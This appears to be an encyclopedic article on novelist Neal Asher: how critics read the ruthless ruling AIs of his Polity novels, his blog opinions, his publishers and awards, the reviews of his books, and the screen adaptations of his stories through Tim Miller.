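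This amounts to conceding the objection. Intelligence and freedom from human biology do not make an AI kind in the novels, because some of the AIs have both and are murderous. In his interviews on the subject, Asher doesn't explain why the AIs in charge turned out well. He probably wrote the bad ones because he needed conflict. He told Kane that his fiction has to have it, and that the real far future will probably have a boring lack of it.

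### Banks's Culture, with more ruthless machines

Asher discovered Banks through a story in the magazine *Interzone*. The second-hand shop where he usually bought his science fiction had none of Banks's books, so he bought his first new book, *Consider Phlebas*, which began the Culture series. In the acknowledgements to *Polity Agent* he thanks Banks for his drones.

In his *Locus* review of *War Bodies*, Letson recalled noticing Asher's likeness to Banks as soon as he began reading Asher's work. Both writers imagine a civilisation beyond scarcity, run by AIs for citizens who have mostly escaped the limits of their bodies and can find adventure in rougher parts of the galaxy. A few books later, Letson noticed a "political-philosophical flavor" quite unlike Banks's, especially in the acerbic extracts that open the chapters. In both series the galaxy is dangerous and somebody has to deal with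 the predators. Asher's version is darker, with more depravity and monsters, and Letson finds the ruthlessness and moral flexibility of its guiding AIs "quite troubling", particularly in the war with the prador.

*War Bodies* shows what he means. Piper's home planet belongs to the Cyberats, who oppose AI and want to replace as much of the human body as possible with machinery. Its ruling faction, the Old Guard, cares more about staying in power than about Cyberat doctrine, much like the politicians Asher complains about. The Polity's AIs set out to undermine the Old Guard and want the people it rules for Piper's army against the prador. They and the Polity's agents watch and guide Piper as he gains complete control over his soldiers' behaviour and loyalty. The benefits meant to justify this may be far in the future.

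Letson thought this might be Asher's most ambitious book, because it gives as much attention to the ethics of leadership as to the battles. The book also makes it hard to call the Polity simply benevolent. The Polity's AIs bring down a bad government partly because they can use its people. That may be defensible in a war for survival, but a human empire would make the same excuse. SF Encyclopedia calls the Polity an "imperium", which seems to fit better here than Asher's "utopian".

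### The same power in human hands

Asher takes a very different view of such power when humans hold it. In 2015 an interviewer for Barnes & Noble asked which of the things he had put his characters through scared him most. He said most were unlikely in his lifetime, but that the technology in the Owner books, which lets an authoritarian government control people completely, was "closer to home".

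Asher reposted a review of *The Departure* from Samizdata, a British political blog, that describes the novel's politics. The reviewer thought Asher had seen a slippery slope and imagined where it would end. In the novel, something like the European Union has taken over the planet because the public was complacent, and has then stopped pretending to be democratic. Cigarettes are illegal, and the state keeps its cleverest scientists under surveillance or locked up.

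On this reading, the Committee and the Polity's AIs come to power in much the same way, with a contented public letting it happen. The Committee's rule leads to pain machines and planned mass killing, while the AIs' rule leads to plenty and eternal life. Asher therefore seems to object to the people who usually get concentrated power, not to concentrated power itself. He spends part of each year in Crete, and in an interview about *Zero Point* he complained to SFX about Greece's corrupt politicians, nepotism, red tape and punitive taxes, which he said were wasting a country of hard-working people. His case for AI rule owes more to this low opinion of officials than to anything he knows about machines. That opinion is a reasonable argument for limiting what governments can do, but a much weaker one for giving unlimited power to somebody else.

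### Where he publishes his opinions

Asher has expressed many of these views on his blog, whose web address comes from *The Skinner*. The blog seems to have started in the first half of 2006, with a post about *The Voyage of the Sable Keech* that ended "Bear with me here … I'm learning." His website, nealasher.co.uk, carries many of the same posts, including early ones.

*Into The Machine* was the tenth in a numbered series of opinion articles he ran in 2007. Others defended genetically modified crops, partly because they need less pesticide, and made fun of literary critics. In *Hype and Agendas*, Asher (2007) accused journalists and scientists of exaggerating the dangers of passive smoking and global warming, and calculated that human emissions of carbon dioxide account for about a thousandth of the greenhouse effect. The calculation is misleading because it relies on the human share of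 each year's emissions, which is small, but the gas builds up, and by 2007 people had raised the amount in the air by more than a third. He ended by advising readers to use their own judgement, since nobody was an "ultimate font of truth in this world (even me)".

By October 2010 Asher was writing a post each morning to warm up for the day's fiction. He knew from the visitor figures that people came for the science fiction, but he also kept writing about Crete, growing chillies and repairing chairs, because he couldn't say much about a novel in progress without spoiling it.

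He also reprints old interviews on both sites, several of them in early 2020, so the date on a post may not be the date of the interview. The "No glands" interview appeared on the blog in April 2020, sixteen years after he gave it. He no longer knew where some of the others were first published, and when he reread the one from 2017, he thought he had been "a tad terse" and tired of the questions.

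That interview is also his latest dated statement on why AIs should rule, and it came five years before ChatGPT. Posts from 2023 to 2026 in which he discusses language models or the risks of AI are hard to find on either site, though both are large and may contain some.

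## How has his work been published, reviewed and adapted?

### Publishers and translators

Macmillan has published Asher's novels in Britain since *Gridlinked*, and since 2006 mostly through Tor, its science-fiction and fantasy imprint. In 2004, when he was on his seventh novel, Asher told a Czech interviewer that he kept getting contracts because he had learned how to "keep on producing", often delivering early, and because the books sold. He suspected that the readers had always been there, and that cheaper small print runs now made it worthwhile for publishers to cater for them.

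Tor Books published the early novels in the United States a couple of years after Macmillan did. Night Shade Books, a smaller firm, later published the Owner, Transformation and Rise of the Jain trilogies, and Pyr published *Dark Diamond* in 2025.

Night Shade published *Prador Moon* and *Shadow of the Scorpion* before Macmillan did, probably because Macmillan had no room for them. Asher doesn't give the reason in his online diary, but Macmillan published *The Voyage of the Sable Keech* in February 2006 and *Polity Agent* later that year, and by December 2005 he was already 85,000 words into *Hilldiggers*. A second publisher could take an extra book without delaying the others. Judging by the diary, Asher wasn't consulted much about how the extra books were sold. He had called the first one *On the Edge of the Sand*, and wrote that the title was changed to *Prador Moon* "for reasons not entirely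 clear to me".

Other firms have published many of his shorter works. Wildside Press in America reissued *The Engineer* with extra stories as *The Engineer ReConditioned* (2006), and collected two novellas about a far-future Africa in *Africa Zero*. NewCon Press, a small British publisher, released *Lockdown Tales* (2020) and its sequel (2023).

Asher publishes some of his other work himself through Amazon. He began with *The Parasite*, because he had not seen a second-hand copy of the 130-page original for less than $50. He then reissued *Mindgames*, *Runcible Tales* and *Mason's Rats*, the last only for the Kindle because it was too short to print. He has also published newer work this way, including the novella *The Bosch* (2020). Fans often ask him to release everything in his files because they are sure they will love it, but he replies, "No they won't". He thinks self-publishing is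 dangerous for a known writer, who can put out "any old twaddle" and still find buyers.

Translations soon followed the Macmillan contract. The German publisher Bastei Lübbe had already published *Gridlinked* and *The Skinner* when it bought four more novels in the first half of 2004. It bought *Cowl* without reading it, and Asher hadn't yet finished another of the four. That year he also got a Portuguese deal for *Cowl* and offers from Moscow and Bucharest. By about 2014 his books were available in about ten languages.

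### Awards

*The Skinner* won the Czech Academy Award for science fiction, fantasy and horror, also called the Salamander, which is Asher's one clear award win. The evidence is a note from his Czech translator, Petr Kotrle. Asher reproduced the note in *Salamander*, with a photograph of the head of the Czech publishing house collecting the prize. Kotrle had an interest in the book's success, but he was also well placed to know whether it had won.

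The table lists this and his other honours, and shows whether each appears in the Science Fiction Awards Database entry *Neal Asher*, last updated in August 2021.

| Honour | Work | Result | In the database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Academy Award | *The Skinner* | Won | No |
| Czech Academy Award | *Gridlinked*; *The Voyage of the Sable Keech* | Shortlisted in separate years | No |
| Philip K. Dick Award, 2006 | *Cowl* | Shortlisted | Yes |
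| British Fantasy Society, 1999 | "Sucker"; the third "Mason's Rats" story | Nominated | No |
| *SF Review*, 2002 | *The Skinner* | Named a best book | No |

A jury chooses the winner of the Philip K. Dick Award, which goes to science fiction first published in the United States as a paperback. *Cowl* is the only Asher book the database lists for a juried prize. The database also covers the British Fantasy Awards but has no entry for him there, so those nominations may have been for a preliminary list rather than the final ballot. The *SF Review* designation is a recommendation, not a prize.

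The database lists thirteen nominations and no wins for Asher. Twelve are placings in magazine readers' polls, and his best results are two third places, for "Softly Spoke the Gabbleduck" in *Asimov's* and "Moral Biology" in *Analog*. It has no entry for him under the Hugo, Nebula, Arthur C. Clarke or British Science Fiction awards, so as of August 2021 he had not won or been a finalist for any of them.

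Editors have chosen his work more often than award juries have, especially his short fiction. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Neal Asher Chronology* lists six of his stories in the American year's-best anthologies edited by Gardner Dozois or by David Hartwell and Kathryn Cramer. Damien Broderick and Paul Di Filippo also included *Shadow of the Scorpion* in their 101 best science-fiction novels of 1985 to 2010, a surprising choice because it is a prequel and few people would call it his major work.

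### Fast, inventive and crowded

American reviewers received *The Skinner* well in 2004. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, praising its speed and its swings between horror and comedy, which it called "black slapstick". Publishers Weekly also found the book rousing, but considered Asher less thoughtful than Ken MacLeod, Iain M. Banks and some other leading British writers.

Asher said in 2017, "My aim, first and foremost, has always been to entertain", and a writer with that aim needn't mind coming second to Banks for thoughtfulness. Some later reviewers did find his work thoughtful. Publishers Weekly's *Books by Neal Asher and Complete Book Reviews* calls *Jupiter War* "unusually thoughtful" and notes the philosophical puzzles amid the fighting in *The Human*. For Letson, the most intriguing part of *The Soldier* was the history behind the battles, which reaches millions of years into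 the galaxy's past. He also liked Asher's insistence that even the most magical-looking technology has a material basis.

A more persistent complaint is that the books contain too much. In Grumpy Old Bookman's *Neal Asher* (2005), a blogger who mostly wrote about publishing argued that *The Skinner* would be better if its 473 pages were cut by a third. He thought it had too many main characters, and in the early chapters he couldn't tell which ones he was supposed to care about. The strange planet also gave him too much to learn at once, and he was inclined to put the book down. Asher's imagination kept him reading until about page 300, when the book became exciting. The blogger recommended Albert Zuckerman's manual *Writing the Blockbuster Novel*. Asher thanked him in the comments and said he was already reading it.

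Kirkus Reviews (2005) made a related criticism of *Cowl*. The reviewer enjoyed the novel's energy and accepted its rules of time travel, but could not work out what the most powerful characters wanted and so found it hard to care what happened to them.

The aim to entertain does not excuse confusing the reader, because people enjoy a story less when they lose track of it. The problem persisted in later books. A reader commenting on *Russell Letson Reviews The Warship by Neal Asher* (2019) was relieved that others also struggled to remember who and what everything was. By *Jack Four* (2021), the setting was so crowded that, in SF Encyclopedia's view, the book needed its detailed glossary. But much of what people enjoy in Asher comes from the same abundance. Publishers Weekly's review *The Soldier* (2018) admired a cast without a single unaltered human and counted the "mind-blowing complexity"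 as a strength. Cutting *The Skinner* by a third would probably have made it easier to follow, but would also have removed some of its creatures, such as the leeches and whelks.

### The case against *Orbus*

Dan Hartland's review of *Orbus* in the online magazine Strange Horizons is far harsher. He wrote "I hate this book" and blamed "sheer, clunking incompetence".

Hartland started with the opening sentence, which takes 33 words to describe some crates and boxes in a ship's hold. Asher calls the collection "varied" and the crates "interesting" without showing how they are either. He also says they sit in a "quadrate cargo scaffold", a detail that never matters again. Hartland thought the whole book had this flat vocabulary and love of pointless detail, and that the characters talked the same way Asher narrated. He also quoted a sentence in which a king's agitation "seems plainly evident",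 and asked how something could be plainly evident and only seem so.

Hartland objected that Asher reports changes in his characters without showing them. Captain Orbus is a former sadist trying to reform. Asher tells readers this repeatedly, but when Orbus sides with a prador, despite all that the prador have done to him, Asher covers the decision in one line. Hartland considered the only notable female character a cipher. He also found little connecting the plot's successive action scenes, which he attributed to Asher's habit of making up his stories as he goes along.

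Hartland conceded that he had not read the earlier Spatterjay novels, that he had found *Cowl* "an endearingly mad romp", and that Asher was very good at monsters. He especially liked the Golgoloth, an ancient prador that stays alive by harvesting body parts from its own young.

The criticisms of the prose are hard to dispute, because Hartland quotes his evidence and Asher's own remarks about his methods lend them some support. In 2004 Asher wrote in his diary that his work was usually good when he was "churning it out", and that the laboured passages often needed revision. While going through the edits of *Orbus* in January 2009, Asher (2009) wrote on his blog that he would have to check the text twice more before publication. He apologised in advance for any remaining mistakes, which he blamed on being pushed past his "boredom threshold". The complaint about plot is more a matter of taste.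 Asher prefers not to know where a story is going, and plenty of readers enjoy the resulting surprises. But he aims to entertain, and by that standard he failed with Hartland, who was bored.

Other critics enjoyed the same qualities. *SFX* called *Orbus* "a powerhouse cocktail of lurid violence", with vivid world-building and grotesque monsters. Pan Macmillan still quotes that line in its publicity, and also quotes *The Times*, which found *Weaponized* "gleeful but superbly controlled", whereas Hartland thought Asher had no control at all. An earlier British magazine review, one of several that Asher collected on his website, treated *Hilldiggers* as a political novel about soldiers and civilian governments after a war.

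Pan Macmillan advertises *Dark Agent*, part of the current trilogy, by quoting *Locus* on the "balls-to-the-walls levels of exuberance and inventiveness" in *Dark Diamond*. *Locus* was praising much the same qualities that Kirkus had enjoyed in *The Skinner* 21 years earlier. Publishers choose such quotes to sell books, so this one doesn't show whether the reviewer had reservations.

### Tim Miller and the screen

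Asher's screen work came about through Tim Miller, the director of *Deadpool* and owner of the animation studio Blur. Miller and David Fincher, the director of *Zodiac*, were developing a film based on *Heavy Metal*, a magazine of science-fiction and fantasy comics. The downthetubes article *Third Heavy Metal Film Planned* described eight or nine animated segments, with Miller, Fincher and the magazine's owner, Kevin Eastman, directing one each. While looking for material, Miller came across "Snow in the Desert", a story Asher had published in 2002 about a hunted man with a secret that people have sought for thousands of years. Miller told Nerdist that he tracked Asher down and asked whether he had anything else like it, and Asher sent him fifty stories.

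The *Heavy Metal* film fell through, but Miller later invited Asher to help think up a story for *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), along with the novelists Greg Bear, Neal Stephenson and Joe Abercrombie and the comics writer Warren Ellis. Miller joked that novelists were cheaper than screenwriters, but his reason for using them was that screenwriters tend to head straight for a goal, while novelists are happier to play with possibilities.

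Miller told 92.9 NIN, an American radio station, that the writers' room lasted only two days, with Ellis on the telephone and everyone else in Los Angeles. He called Asher an "idea factory" and said that everybody contributed. But the idea he could most easily trace to the finished film was Abercrombie's scarred soldier, who has been surgically turned into a machine fighter and takes drugs for the pain. She became Grace, one of the main characters. Miller did not attribute anything in the film to Asher, and many of the early stories were dropped once Linda Hamilton looked likely to return as Sarah Connor.

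*Love, Death + Robots*, a Netflix anthology of short animated films that Miller created with Fincher, has adapted three of Asher's stories. "Snow in the Desert" appeared in the second volume in 2021, nineteen years after the story was published. "Mason's Rats" and "Bad Travelling" followed in the third volume in 2022.

Asher also wrote "Bad Travelling". He already had the story in his files when the American editor David Lee Summers asked him for something nautical for the anthology *Space Pirates*. It follows a disastrous voyage on an alien sea full of nasty creatures, though Asher points out that the planet isn't Spatterjay. The Directors Series' *David Fincher's "Love, Death & Robots"* (2023) describes the episode as a succinct adaptation of his tale, and Author Wars' *Bad Travelling* lists the story in the series' official anthology. Asher reprinted it in *Fantastical* (2023).

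Hogg (2022) noted in *The Dazzling Visual Diversity and Artistry* that the episode was Fincher's first work as a director of animation. It also won an Annie Award, an animation prize bigger than any Asher's books have won. According to The Fincher Analyst's *The Screenplay for "Love, Death + Robots"* (2024), the award went to Andrew Kevin Walker for writing the script, which he adapted from Asher's story.
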